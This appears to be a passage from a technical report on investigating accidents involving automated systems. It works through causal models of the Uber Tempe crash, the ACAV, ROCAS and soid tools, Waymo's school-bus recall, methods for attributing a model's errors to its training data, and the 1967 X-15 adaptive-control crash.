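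The earlier versions also let the investigator give other variables values they never had. If lightning and an arsonist's match would each have burned down a forest on its own, those versions count each as a cause of the fire. Under the 2015 version, only the two together are a cause, and each is part of it. This distinguishes the fire from one that needed both the lightning and the match, in which case each would be a cause by itself. Halpern claims that his definition gives useful answers, but not that he has proved it is the right one.

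### A simplified model of the Tempe crash

The following model reduces the Uber crash to five yes/no variables, with 1 for yes:

- L: the pedestrian's label keeps changing
- H: the software discards her tracking history
- S: the software is set to suppress emergency braking
- O: the operator is not watching the road
- C: the car hits the pedestrian

L, S and O are all 1 at the start. Two equations determine the rest, where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or":

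H = L

C = O ∧ (H ∨ S)

According to the first equation, the software discards the history whenever the label changes. The second assumes that an attentive operator would have prevented the collision, and that without one, either discarding the history or suppression would have been enough to make the car brake too late. This drastically simplified model leaves out speeds, distances, the goals attached to each label and Volvo's inactive braking system, so its results illustrate the method but are not findings about the crash.

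All five variables were 1 in the crash. Setting O to 0 makes C = 0, so the operator's inattention is a cause. Setting L to 0 makes H = 0, but S still produces a collision. Changing H or S alone doesn't change C either. Holding other variables at their real values doesn't reveal another cause, because those values are all 1. The but-for test would therefore identify the operator's inattention as the only cause, even though the software had two faults.

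Under the modified definition, a combination of variables can also be a cause. Setting both H and S to 0 prevents the collision, but setting only one of them to 0 does not, so H and S together are a cause. L and S together are also a cause, because L determines H.

The "or" in the second equation probably misdescribes Uber's software, which suppressed braking only in emergencies. If the software had kept the history and predicted the pedestrian's path correctly at least 2.1 seconds before impact, it could have braked within its limits, and suppression would never have begun. The equation would then be C = O ∧ H.

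| Event | C = O ∧ (H ∨ S) | C = O ∧ H |
|---|---|---|
| Changing label, L | Part of a cause | Cause |
| Discarded history, H | Part of a cause | Cause |
| Braking suppression, S | Part of a cause | Not a cause |
| Inattentive operator, O | Cause | Cause |

Both equations fit everything that happened on the night of the crash. To choose between them, an investigator would have to rerun the software with the history kept and suppression still on. Uber's rerun could not distinguish them, because its newer software kept the history but had no suppression, and both equations predict no collision in that case.

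### ACAV: finding the error in a recording

A real recording contains thousands of messages between software modules, most of them irrelevant to the crash. *ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that searches such recordings automatically. It takes messages from Baidu's Apollo 7.0, including the car's position, the road users it detected, their predicted paths and the car's plan. The tool divides the recording into 0.08-second frames.

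ACAV first cuts the recording into segments wherever the situation changes, such as when the car approaches a junction or makes a new driving decision. It then discards segments in which more than 80 per cent of the frames show no junction, crosswalk, stop sign or relevant road user. In one example, this shortened 17 seconds of recording to 4. Across 110 simulated crashes, ACAV removed 62 per cent of the frames and kept 94 per cent of those the researchers considered critical. Keeping just the last 8 seconds before each crash would have preserved only 83 per cent of the critical frames. This suggests that the 7 seconds of images in the UN drafts may miss the start of some accidents.

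In the second stage, ACAV marks frames that break rules drawn from California's driver handbook and traffic laws. Under one rule, a decision to overtake at an intersection is improper. For each marked frame, the tool plots the car's planned distance along its path against time. A rectangle on the graph shows which stretch of road another vehicle blocks and when. ACAV draws one rectangle from the path the software predicted for that vehicle and another from the path the vehicle later took in the recording.

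Suppose the software predicts that a van will leave the stretch between 20 and 25 metres ahead within two seconds, and plans to arrive there after three. The van stays for four seconds. The plan would have avoided the van if it had moved as predicted, but conflicts with its actual movement, so ACAV reports a wrong trajectory prediction. If the software had instead given the van the priority "ignore", ACAV would report a wrong priority. ACAV checks for other causes only if the prediction was right. It looks first for a bad driving decision, then for an unsafe speed, and finally for a car that failed to follow its plan.

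ACAV found at least one such error in 103 of the 110 crashes. The other seven were minor scrapes. But all the crashes took place in rain or snow, and ACAV reported a loss of control in all 103, so that finding does little to distinguish them.

A more demanding test used 1,206 crashes from copies of Apollo in which the researchers had planted one of eight known faults. ACAV identified the right kind of error in 96 per cent of the crashes with prediction faults and 86 per cent of those with planning faults. Sun and colleagues counted an error as the main cause if it lasted much longer than the others. This rule makes scoring convenient, but a brief error can also be the main cause of a crash.

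ACAV does not rerun the software, so it cannot test whether a crash would have happened without the error it reports. It also has no category for perception errors. In the Tempe crash, it would probably have reported the wrong trajectory prediction, which the NTSB's table already shows, but not the changing labels that led to it. Because it assumes the recorded positions of other road users are correct, it could not detect that the car had missed someone entirely.

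### ROCAS: changing the scene, then the settings

*ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) reruns the crash in a simulator, using the recorded positions of the car and the vehicles around it. It then looks for the smallest change to the scene that prevents the accident and, separately, the smallest change to the software's settings that prevents it.

In one test, a car running the research software LAV stopped for no apparent reason in a roundabout. ROCAS first changed the surroundings without changing the software, giving priority to objects close to the car and in front of it. When it removed a red truck, the car drove on, so the truck had triggered the stop. ROCAS then compared the messages between modules in the two runs to find the first module that behaved differently.

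Finally, ROCAS put the truck back and changed settings in that module. LAV brakes if a neural network's estimate of the probability that it should brake is above 0.1. The truck looked slightly like a red light, and the network's estimate was about 0.2. Raising the threshold to 0.5 let the car drive on, but raising the car's maximum speed made no difference.

Both searches have to leave the events before the accident roughly unchanged, because otherwise ROCAS could prevent any crash by keeping the car parked.

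Apollo has 1,114 settings, and comparing the messages reduced the number the tool had to search by about 86 per cent on average. Without this comparison, the tool found nothing in 12 hours.

Feng and colleagues tested ROCAS on 144 simulated accidents of 12 types whose causes earlier studies had confirmed. ROCAS found the responsible setting for ten types. In one of them, Apollo treated anything moving at less than 0.99 metres per second as stationary and collided with a car moving at 0.98. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 prevented the collision. ROCAS failed when another vehicle hit the stationary car from the side or behind, and when the car had no possible route to its destination. In both cases the software lacked a necessary feature, so changing its settings could not fix the problem.

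ROCAS calls the setting it finds a "misconfiguration", but a setting that prevents one accident is not necessarily better in general. In another type of accident, LAV stopped for a traffic light meant for a different road, and ROCAS prevented this by raising the braking threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. With that setting, the car could drive through a red light on its own road whenever the network's estimate was below 0.9. The researchers tested the new settings on 200 slightly altered versions of the original runs, and the cars completed more of their trips. This is useful evidence, but such similar scenes would probably not reveal new dangers elsewhere. Changing a threshold also neither corrects nor explains the network's mistake of giving the red truck a braking probability of 0.2.

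ROCAS can change several settings at once, so it could in principle find two faults that were each enough to cause a crash, but only if both are in the one module it searches. It would fail on the first Tempe model if the history rule and braking suppression were settings in different modules, because correcting either module alone would still leave a collision. In an end-to-end system, ROCAS can identify the object that triggered an accident but not the module or setting responsible. Its results also depend on the simulator, as Waymo's do.

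### soid: answering questions with a logical solver

Reruns can test only a limited number of examples. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) presents soid, a tool that uses logic to cover every input in a chosen range. Soid needs the decision program, including anything it learned, and the inputs logged at the moment in question. It runs the program with symbols in place of some of the numbers to produce a formula for each path through the code. It then uses a solver, software that checks whether logical formulas can be true, to answer the investigator's question.

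For example, a solver could prove that the pump controller opens valve B at every pressure above 3.56 bar when the tank is at 40 per cent and the town is drawing 12 litres a second. Reruns could only check one pressure at a time.

An investigator can ask soid whether the program did something, whether it might have done it in at least one case within a range, or whether it would have done it in every case in that range. The tool gives an example when the answer to a "might" question is yes, and a counterexample when the answer to a "would" question is no. The investigator can use either to choose the next question.

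Judson and colleagues tested soid on a simulated crash at an intersection. One car signalled a right turn but went straight, and a second car, driven by a learned controller, entered the intersection without the right of way and collided with the first. The researchers had trained three versions of the controller with reinforcement learning. They penalized the first version heavily for crashing, rewarded the second only for speed, and rewarded the third mainly for crashing.

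All three versions of the car drove into the intersection, so the crash alone could not distinguish them. The first question was whether the car might have waited if the other car's signal had been different. The first version might have waited, but the versions trained for speed and to crash would have gone ahead regardless. A further question was whether the car might have waited if the other car's position had also been different. The version trained to crash might have, but the version trained for speed would still have gone ahead. Most answers took less than 20 seconds, but those covering a range of positions took between two and five minutes.

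The 2023 version of soid did not support deep neural networks, so it could not have analysed the perception system of a modern car. It also assumed that the program always gives the same output for the same input. And it considers only the program's decision, not how other road users would respond. It can prove that a car would have waited, but an investigator needs a simulator to find out whether waiting would have prevented the collision.

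### Explaining one output of a classifier

The definition of actual cause also applies to a single output of a trained model. In this case the model is the equation, so an investigator with a preserved copy can run it on a different input rather than assume what it would return.

On the ordinary night at the waterworks, the tank was at 95 per cent, the pressure was 3.6 bar and the controller opened valve B with a score of 2.4. Lowering only the level reading to 40 per cent reduces the score to 0.4, and lowering only the pressure reading to 3.1 bar reduces it to 1.4, so the controller still opens B in both cases. Lowering both readings reduces the score to −0.6, and the controller opens valve A. The two readings together therefore caused the command, and each is part of the cause. In the debris case, where the level was already 40 per cent, the pressure was a cause by itself.

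Judson and colleagues also used soid to test a decision tree, a series of yes/no tests learned from data, that estimated people's health risk. One of its inputs was body mass index. The program around it was designed for kilograms and metres but received pounds and inches. The decision tree classified a person weighing about 250 pounds as low risk. soid took about four seconds to find that some other weight would have changed the result to high risk.

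Say that person is 70 inches tall. Their body mass index is about 36, but the faulty program calculates 250 ÷ 70² = 0.05. For the program to calculate even 30, they would have to weigh 147,000 pounds. A counterfactual this absurd would quickly lead an investigator to check the units. Examining the decision tree alone would not reveal the error, because the tree was working correctly.

For an image or a lidar scan, the variables can be regions that the investigator hides one at a time or in combination. In the Tempe recording, hiding only the bicycle or only the pedestrian's legs might leave the label unchanged, while hiding both might change it. Checking every combination soon takes a lot of computation, since there are more than a million for 20 regions. The result may also depend on what replaces a hidden region, because a black patch is an unusual input. Investigators should try several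 replacements and rely only on results that hold for all of them.

### Variables, normal behaviour and blame

A serious objection to the Halpern-Pearl definition is that its answer depends on the variables in the model. Add to the first Tempe model a variable R, meaning that suppression alone makes the car brake too late:

R = S ∧ ¬H

C = O ∧ (H ∨ R)

Here ¬ means "not". The new model predicts a collision in exactly the same circumstances as the old one. But R was 0 in the crash, because the software had discarded the history. If R stays at 0 and the software keeps the history, there is no collision. Discarded history is now a cause by itself, and suppression is no longer part of any cause. A company defending its suppression feature would prefer this model.

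Halpern obtains the same effect by adding a variable to the forest-fire model. He regards this as an advantage because the extra variable shows that the investigator cares how the fire came about. That is a reasonable reply when one person builds the model, but less so when the parties to an accident care about different things. Investigators can limit the problem by publishing their model and adding a mechanism only where there is evidence for it, such as a witness who saw whose rock hit the bottle.

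The definition also gives some strange results unless it includes a notion of what is normal. Halpern describes a bodyguard who puts an antidote in a man's coffee. An assassin then poisons the coffee, but only because the antidote is there, and the man survives. With the poison held fixed, the man would have died without the antidote, so the definition counts the antidote as a cause of his survival, even though the assassin would not have poisoned the coffee without it.

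To deal with such cases, *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) adds a theory of defaults, or what normally happens, to an earlier version of the definition. Situations less normal than the real one then don't count as evidence of a cause. Poisoned coffee without an antidote is such a situation, because this assassin would not normally create it.

Someone then has to decide what is normal for a self-driving car. Frequency is a poor guide, because a classifier's mistakes may be common but still unacceptable. ACAV uses traffic rules, and an investigator could also use the claims in a developer's safety case. Both exist before the accident, so neither side can easily adjust them afterwards. But they describe how the car should behave, so they give little help in judging whether a value inside its neural network was normal.

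Finding a cause also does not settle who is to blame. The operator's inattention is a cause in every version of the Tempe model. A larger model might also include Uber's decision to put one person in each car instead of two, but the definition gives no way to decide which deserved more blame. Judson and colleagues quote the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote that "even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked." Their three cars caused the same crash in the same way, but a court would presumably punish a company more severely if it had trained its car to crash than if its car had relied on a misleading turn signal.

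soid can show whether a program's behaviour is consistent with a purpose, but the researchers do not claim that the program has intentions. What such a finding means for the company responsible is a legal question.

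## Waymo and school buses: tracing a fault to its origin

On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car with no safety operator aboard passed a stopped school bus in Atlanta while students were getting off. The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arm was out. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car came from a side street and stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near the students, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. The agency opened an investigation on 17 October. It thought similar incidents had probably happened before, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

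The Austin Independent School District in Texas has cameras on its buses that film passing vehicles. In a 2025 letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066*, the district counted 19 violations between the start of the school year and 20 November. In one, a Waymo car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

### Waymo's diagnosis

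Waymo explained the fault in a recall notice of 10 December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its ADS includes features that keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. On 20 August Waymo released software that changed how the ADS predicts what other road users intend to do, and it deployed the software broadly in mid-September. With the new predictions, the ADS could wrongly classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on. The features existed before this release, but by Waymo's account the behaviour appeared only with it.

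Between 5 and 17 November Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles. The new software no longer prioritized clearing the way over remaining stopped for a bus with active signals. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions.

An engineer could test this diagnosis by replaying the recorded encounters with the old and new prediction methods, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether the car decides to drive on only with the new one. Waymo does not describe such a test in the notice or say whether the new method came from retraining, a different network or hand-written code. It also left the form's field for the cause blank.

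The fault probably does not account for every violation. Austin had counted 19 violations by 20 November, compared with Waymo's 12 citations. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the Atlanta schools' count of nine began in May 2025, three months before the August release. These totals do not include the date of each violation, so they cannot prove that the problem existed before the release.

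### Violations after the repair

Five of Austin's 19 violations came after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that software updates were in place. Some or all of those cars may still have had the old software, because the rollout lasted until 17 November. The later violations are harder to explain by the rollout. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reported a 20th citation as of 1 December, and FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* listed four more violations, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January.

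Austin's count therefore rose by five in seven and a half weeks, or about four and a half weeks of school if holidays took up three. At the earlier rate of 1.5 a week, about seven cases would be expected in those school weeks, and even if the rate hadn't changed, chance would produce five or fewer about three times in ten. Five cases are too few to show that the repair worked or to rule out a substantial improvement.

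The January incident unfolded differently from the one in the recall notice. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus with strobing red lights and two extended stop arms. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the worker answered.

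The November repair could hardly have helped if the software accepted a worker's answer that the signals were inactive. But the NTSB has not determined the probable cause, and its preliminary account does not explain why the car needed a worker's answer or what images the worker saw.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the defect, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the remedy date, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA also wants to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports", as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

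Most of the incidents came after the remedy, but that period was much longer than the two months between the broad deployment and the remedy, so the majority does not mean that violations became more frequent. Outsiders cannot calculate the rates because NHTSA's filing marks the total count as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. The NTSB is also examining an incident that occurred in Austin on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026).

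### What a failed repair says about the cause

Violations after a complete rollout show that the repair did not remove every cause of the behaviour, but the diagnosis may still have been right. Waymo may have found and repaired one fault while another kept causing the same violation, or its repair may have covered only some of the situations in which the original fault arose. Similarly, if the waterworks replaced a stuck level sensor and debris later made the controller drain the tank, the first diagnosis would still have been right.

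Even a successful repair would have been weak evidence for the diagnosis, because Waymo's update, like Uber's after the Tempe crash, included other changes.

The table lists possible origins and ways to test them. The examples for training data, labels and the objective (the quantity that training is meant to minimize or maximize) are hypothetical.

| Origin | How it could make a car pass a bus | Test |
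|---|---|---|
| Training data | Too few examples of some signal lights or viewing angles | Add examples and retrain |
| Labels | Annotators marked strobing lights as off when an image caught them dark | Check the guidelines and relabel a sample |
| Objective | Training penalized holding up traffic more than passing a bus | Change the penalties and retrain |
| Planner rules | Clearing the way overrides staying put | Replay with the priority reversed |
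| Remote assistance | A worker gives a wrong answer | Examine the question, images and answer, then replay with the correct answer |

Waymo's notice suggests that the planner applied its priorities to wrong predictions, and the January incident suggests a fault in remote assistance. There is also some indirect evidence of a perception problem. In early December the Austin district provided seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that it had collected data on "various light patterns and conditions". This suggests its engineers were at least considering whether the cars recognized all the signals, though they may have wanted to rule the problem out.

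### Estimating the effect of one training example

If replay shows that a learned component made the error, an investigator can ask how its output would have differed without a particular training example. The direct test is to remove the example and retrain the component, but repeating this for millions of examples would be impractical. Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimate the result without retraining. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to modern machine learning.

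Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its average loss, a measure of error, over n examples. Removing an example z changes an output f by approximately

Δf ≈ (1/n) × ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here the gradient ∇L(z) describes how the loss on z changes as each parameter increases, and ∇f does the same for the output. The Hessian H describes how sharply the average loss curves around the trained parameters. The formula estimates how far the parameters would move without z, then converts that movement into a change in the output. The parameters move less where the loss curves sharply, because the other examples constrain them more.

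Suppose a model predicts how many seconds a school bus will stay at a stop. It multiplies the number of waiting children, x, by a single parameter, θ. The loss for an actual time y is ½(θx − y)². The training data contain four stops, one of which is mislabeled. The bus stayed 50 seconds, but the annotator recorded 30 because he stopped the clock when the doors closed instead of when the stop arm retracted.

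With the correct label, training would give θ = 10. With the wrong one it gives θ = 9, so the model predicts 54 seconds for six children instead of 60. H is the average of x², which is (1 + 25 + 49 + 25) ÷ 4 = 25. The gradient for the mislabelled stop is 5 × (45 − 30) = 75, and ∇f is 6. Removing that stop should therefore change the prediction by about

¼ × 6 × 75 ÷ 25 = 4.5 seconds.

| Children at the stop | Recorded seconds | Estimated change if removed | Change after retraining |
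|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| 5 | 50 | −1.5 | −2.0 |
| 7 | 70 | −2.9 | −5.8 |
| 5 | 30 (should be 50) | +4.5 | +6.0 |

The mislabelled stop is the only one whose removal lengthens the prediction. The formula underestimates the larger effects because it assumes a slight change to the data, and removing one of four examples is a large change.

### Cheaper estimators

The bus model's H is a single number, but for a network with 10 million parameters, H would have 100 trillion entries and take up 400 terabytes at 4 bytes per entry, so practical methods approximate H or avoid it.

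TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020), uses saved checkpoints instead. At each checkpoint, it multiplies the gradient of the loss on a training example by the gradient of the loss on the case being investigated. It then adds the products, weighted by the size of the training steps. A positive total suggests that the example reduced the error on that case, and a negative total suggests that the example increased it.

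At the bus model's final checkpoint, the gradient of the loss on the six-child case is 6 × (54 − 60) = −36. Multiplying this by the mislabelled stop's gradient of 75 gives −2,700, while the other three products are positive. TracIn would therefore also identify the wrong label.

*TRAK* (Park and colleagues, 2023) uses random projections to compress each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers, which reduces the computation needed for the comparison. It also averages the results over several trained models to reduce the influence of chance in any one training run.

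### From poisoned data to robot demonstrations

Some early experiments on tracing faults to training data studied deliberate sabotage. In a poisoning attack, someone inserts examples into the training data to make the trained model misbehave. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan and colleagues (2022) worked back from one such misbehaviour to the training data. Their tool grouped training examples by their effect on the model's parameters, then used approximate unlearning to test which groups the misbehaviour did not depend on. It discarded those groups and repeated the process on the rest.

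Across six kinds of attack on image and malware classifiers, over 98.4 per cent of the examples the tool identified were poisoned, and it found over 96.8 per cent of the poisoned examples. These results are impressive, but an attacker's examples all serve one purpose, while the examples behind an ordinary driving error may each contribute very little and have nothing obvious in common.

Chang and colleagues later extended attribution to larger models in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025). They searched more than 160 billion tokens, or pieces of text, for examples that influenced a language model with 8 billion parameters. Their method was best at finding influential examples, but an ordinary text search was better at finding passages that contained the relevant fact. An investigator who looks only for training examples resembling the accident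 could therefore miss the ones that affected the model most.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) compared estimates of how removing training data would change a model's output with the results of retraining on the reduced data. Estimates from existing methods often correlated only weakly with the retraining results, while the paper's own method came close to predicting them. That method works backwards through the whole training run to calculate how the final output depends on each example. This is strong evidence that a model's output can be traced accurately to its training data, but the method applies to a particular run, so an investigator would need the original code, data order and random seeds.

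*CUPID* (Agia et al., 2025) estimated how each human demonstration affected a learned robot controller's success at a whole task. On one set of simulated tasks, new controllers trained on less than a third of the data, selected using these estimates, could match the best published performance. This method is closer to accident investigation than attribution for a single label is, because the robot's actions affect what happens next. But *CUPID* bases its estimates on a set of trial runs, and an accident provides only one run.

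### Why attribution can fail

The influence formula assumes that training has reached a stable minimum, where a small change in the data moves the parameters only slightly. Training a deep network often stops before such a point, and different runs can end with very different parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found influence estimates fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. Bae and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found that the estimates often match the results of retraining poorly because they instead describe the effect of small adjustments to the existing model.

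Random variation between training runs also hides small effects. If removing a suspect example changes a detection score by 0.001, but changing only the random seed changes it by 0.05, investigators couldn't isolate the example's effect by retraining once. And if a thousand nearly identical images with the same wrong label together caused the error, removing any one of them may have no visible effect.

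Investigators should remove the suspect examples as a group and retrain the model with several seeds, then repeat the process with an equal number of randomly chosen examples removed instead. If the error disappears in nine of ten models trained without the suspect examples, but in only one of ten trained without the random ones, the suspect examples very probably contributed to it.

Attribution cannot identify an example that was never in the data. In the pump's debris case, it would rank correctly labelled hours with high pressure and a full tank, because the data contained no hours with high pressure and a low tank. To find such a gap, an investigator has to count how often relevant combinations of conditions occur, then add examples of the missing ones and retrain the model. For school buses, the combinations might include light pattern, viewing angle and weather. If retraining corrected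 the error, that would show the added examples were sufficient, though other changes might have worked too.

### Training records and what NHTSA requested

An investigator would need these records to trace a fault to training:

- The exact version of the data set, including deleted examples and the order in which training used them
- The labels, their revision history and the guidelines that annotators followed
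- The training code, settings and objective, with the versions of the supporting software
- The random seeds
- Checkpoints from throughout training, including the optimizer's state, the running averages that many training methods use to choose the next step
- Evaluation results for each release, including tests that it failed

The checkpoints need not take up much space. For a network with 100 million parameters at 4 bytes each, the parameters occupy 400 megabytes, and a common optimizer adds twice as much. A hundred checkpoints would therefore take up 120 gigabytes. The sensor data used for training could be far larger, and privacy law may require a company to delete some of it. (A controller that continues to learn in operation also needs a record of each update, a problem that the section on the X-15 takes up.)

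In December 2025 NHTSA asked Waymo for much of what an investigator needs to locate a fault in the driving software. The agency's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) covers the software version in each incident, video synchronized with planned paths and predicted trajectories, and an explanation of the automated driving system's decisions. It also covers any remote assistance recordings, test results, and relevant design changes since March 2020.

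No item in the request names training data, labels or checkpoints. The agency's definitions of the system and of documents are broad enough to include data and databases, and one item asks how Waymo detects and classifies stopped school buses, so some training records might fall within it. An explicit request would leave less room for dispute. (METR's request for access to training in the OpenAI investigation comes up in a later section.)

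None of the public investigation documents on the Uber, Cruise and Waymo cases describes using training-data attribution, and no other public accident report appears to do so. In the school-bus case, investigators would first apply such methods to the August prediction change, if Waymo's records show that it involved retraining.

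## The X-15 crash of 1967: controllers that change in operation

Waymo's driving software changed when the company released a new version, so investigators could ask which version had passed a school bus. Other controllers change while they are running. An early example was the MH-96, an adaptive flight control system that adjusted its own settings in flight. Of the three X-15s, rocket-powered research aircraft flown by NASA and the US Air Force, only the third had this system. That aircraft broke up over California on 15 November 1967, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams.

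NASA reopened the case decades later because of the risk to new aerospace vehicles. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only crew loss in a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. NASA has since borrowed ideas from the X-15 for its Space Launch System rocket, according to its article *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*.

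The MH-96 had no learned component. Its designers wrote a fixed rule for changing three numbers, one each for pitch, roll and yaw. But the accident shows how much harder it is to explain what a controller did when its settings depend on what has happened since take-off.

### How the MH-96 set its gain

The MH-96 steadied the aircraft by moving the tail surfaces to counter unwanted rotation. Its gain was the number of degrees it moved a surface for each degree per second of rotation. In thin air the surfaces have little effect, so the gain has to be high. In dense air a high gain makes the system overcorrect, first one way and then the other. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) uses the term "critical gain" for the value at which this oscillation is about to start.

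The MH-96 found the critical gain by trial, raising the gain until a slight oscillation began and then keeping the oscillation small. Thompson and Welsh explain in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* that a filter passed only signals near the frequency at which the controls would start to oscillate. The circuit then compared the strength of those signals with a fixed reference, and motors turned the gain up if the signals were weaker than the reference or down if they were stronger.

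Suppose, with invented numbers, that oscillation starts when the gain times the effectiveness of the control surfaces reaches 10. At high altitude the effectiveness is 20, so the critical gain is 0.5. If the aircraft dives and the effectiveness rises to 50, the critical gain falls to 0.2. A gain of 0.5 is then two and a half times the critical value until the circuit lowers it.

The circuit could set the gain too low or too high. Electrical noise, turbulence and the pilot's movements contained some of the frequencies that the filter passed, so they could lower the gain needlessly. Large, slow signals could overload the electronics and hide a real oscillation, and the gain would then keep rising. The oscillation would grow until the control surfaces reached their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second, and then sustain itself. Because the X-15 used the same tail surfaces for pitch and roll,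 overloading the controls in one axis could also leave the pilot with no control in the other.

### From launch to break-up

A B-52 bomber released the X-15 at 45,000 feet. The table condenses the timeline from Barshi, Statler and Orr's *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*.

| Seconds after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 60 | Electrical disturbance begins |
| 81 | Adams reports computer and instrument warning lights |
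| 87 | He changes the mode of his main attitude display |
| 93 to 113 | He rocks the wings for an experiment, and the nose starts drifting right |
| 178 | He switches to manual control of the thrusters |
| 226 | Disturbance ends |
| 234 | He reports a spin |
| 263 | The aircraft leaves the spin in an upside-down dive |
| 270 | The MH-96 begins its final oscillation |
| 287 | The aircraft starts to break up |

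The disturbance came from sparking in the motor of an experimental probe on the right wingtip. Managers had not required tests of the probe in flight conditions because they did not consider it critical to the flight. Thompson and Welsh found that, while it lasted, the disturbance frequently drove the gains below their critical values and slowed their return.

A low gain weakened control from the tail surfaces and also affected the small thrusters that steered the X-15 near the top of its climb, at 266,000 feet. The MH-96 switched them on based on the gain, so the low gains probably explain why the thrusters worked only intermittently while Adams was rocking the wings.

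Adams did not correct the drift, and controllers told him he was in "real good shape" 36 seconds before he reported the spin. His display had two modes, and Barshi and colleagues found that his control movements after he took over the thrusters suited the mode he was not using. The original accident board suspected vertigo. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* reports that the board recommended medical screening of future pilots and a heading indicator in the control room. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation had impaired Adams during the climb or the experiments, but their finding does not rule out disorientation in the last minute before the spin.

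After the spin, the gain was dangerously high for the conditions. When an X-15 descended from high altitude, slack in the mechanical controls delayed the gain's drop from its maximum, according to NASA's 1971 report. The report says the controls became overloaded immediately after Adams recovered from the spin, and the aircraft's violent motions continued undamped until they broke it apart. Barshi and colleagues instead attribute the break-up to loads from the rapid movement of the control surfaces.

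Both accounts include the MH-96 among the causes. Adams was supposed to disengage the system when he took manual control, and Barshi and colleagues think that doing so would probably have prevented the oscillation. They also conclude that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground controllers had ended the mission at the first clear signs of trouble.

### Evidence from telemetry and simulation

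The aircraft recorded the adaptive system's gains along with its own motion, the pilot's inputs and the positions of the control surfaces, so investigators could see how the system had changed its gains during the flight. Noise appeared in every channel of the telemetry, the data radioed to the ground, 60 seconds after launch. This showed precisely when the disturbance began, but the noise also made the readings less reliable. Ground radar supplied independent measurements of altitude and speed. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, combined reconstructed flight data with a simulation of the MH-96 and concluded that failures of the power supply and instruments had affected Adams's decisions as well as the aircraft.

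A simulation made without the recorded data is much less convincing. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2008) says that no flight data from the crash were available, although Thompson and Welsh had published some in 1970. Its simulation was based on the radio transcript and represented the disturbance as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, entered a spin and developed oscillations in the gain system. *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System* (Dydek, 2007) adds that these oscillations prevented the gain from adjusting correctly.

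The resemblance shows that such a failure could produce a similar accident, but not that it caused this one. The NASA accounts describe electrical noise and unsuitable gains, not the loss of most of one control surface. The simulation replaced Adams with a formula that followed the planned path, so it could not test whether he had misread his display. It also did not reproduce his recovery from the spin. Dydek and colleagues claim that a modern adaptive controller would have flown all 200 or so X-15 flights safely, which goes well beyond their evidence from a test against a fault they had chosen themselves.

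### Rebuilding a version that no longer exists

The MH-96 had only three gains, so the aircraft could record them continuously. A learned controller that trains as it runs may change a million parameters every second. (In 2006, NASA flew a neural network that learned in real time, while engineers simulated failures through the flight controls.) By the time investigators arrive, the controller may have overwritten the parameters that produced the harmful command, and the software's release number won't identify those parameters.

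Investigators can rebuild the missing version by starting from the last checkpoint before the accident and repeating every later update. They would need:

- the checkpoint, including the optimizer's state
- all the data the controller learned from after the checkpoint, in order, and any older data it was still reusing
- the random seeds, which determine the examples it drew and the actions it tried
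- the exact software version, and preferably the same type of processor

The order of updates matters because each update starts from the result of the one before. Suppose each update moves a parameter halfway to a target. If the parameter starts at 0 and the targets are 10 and then 0, it moves to 5 and then to 2.5. With the targets in the opposite order, it ends at 5.

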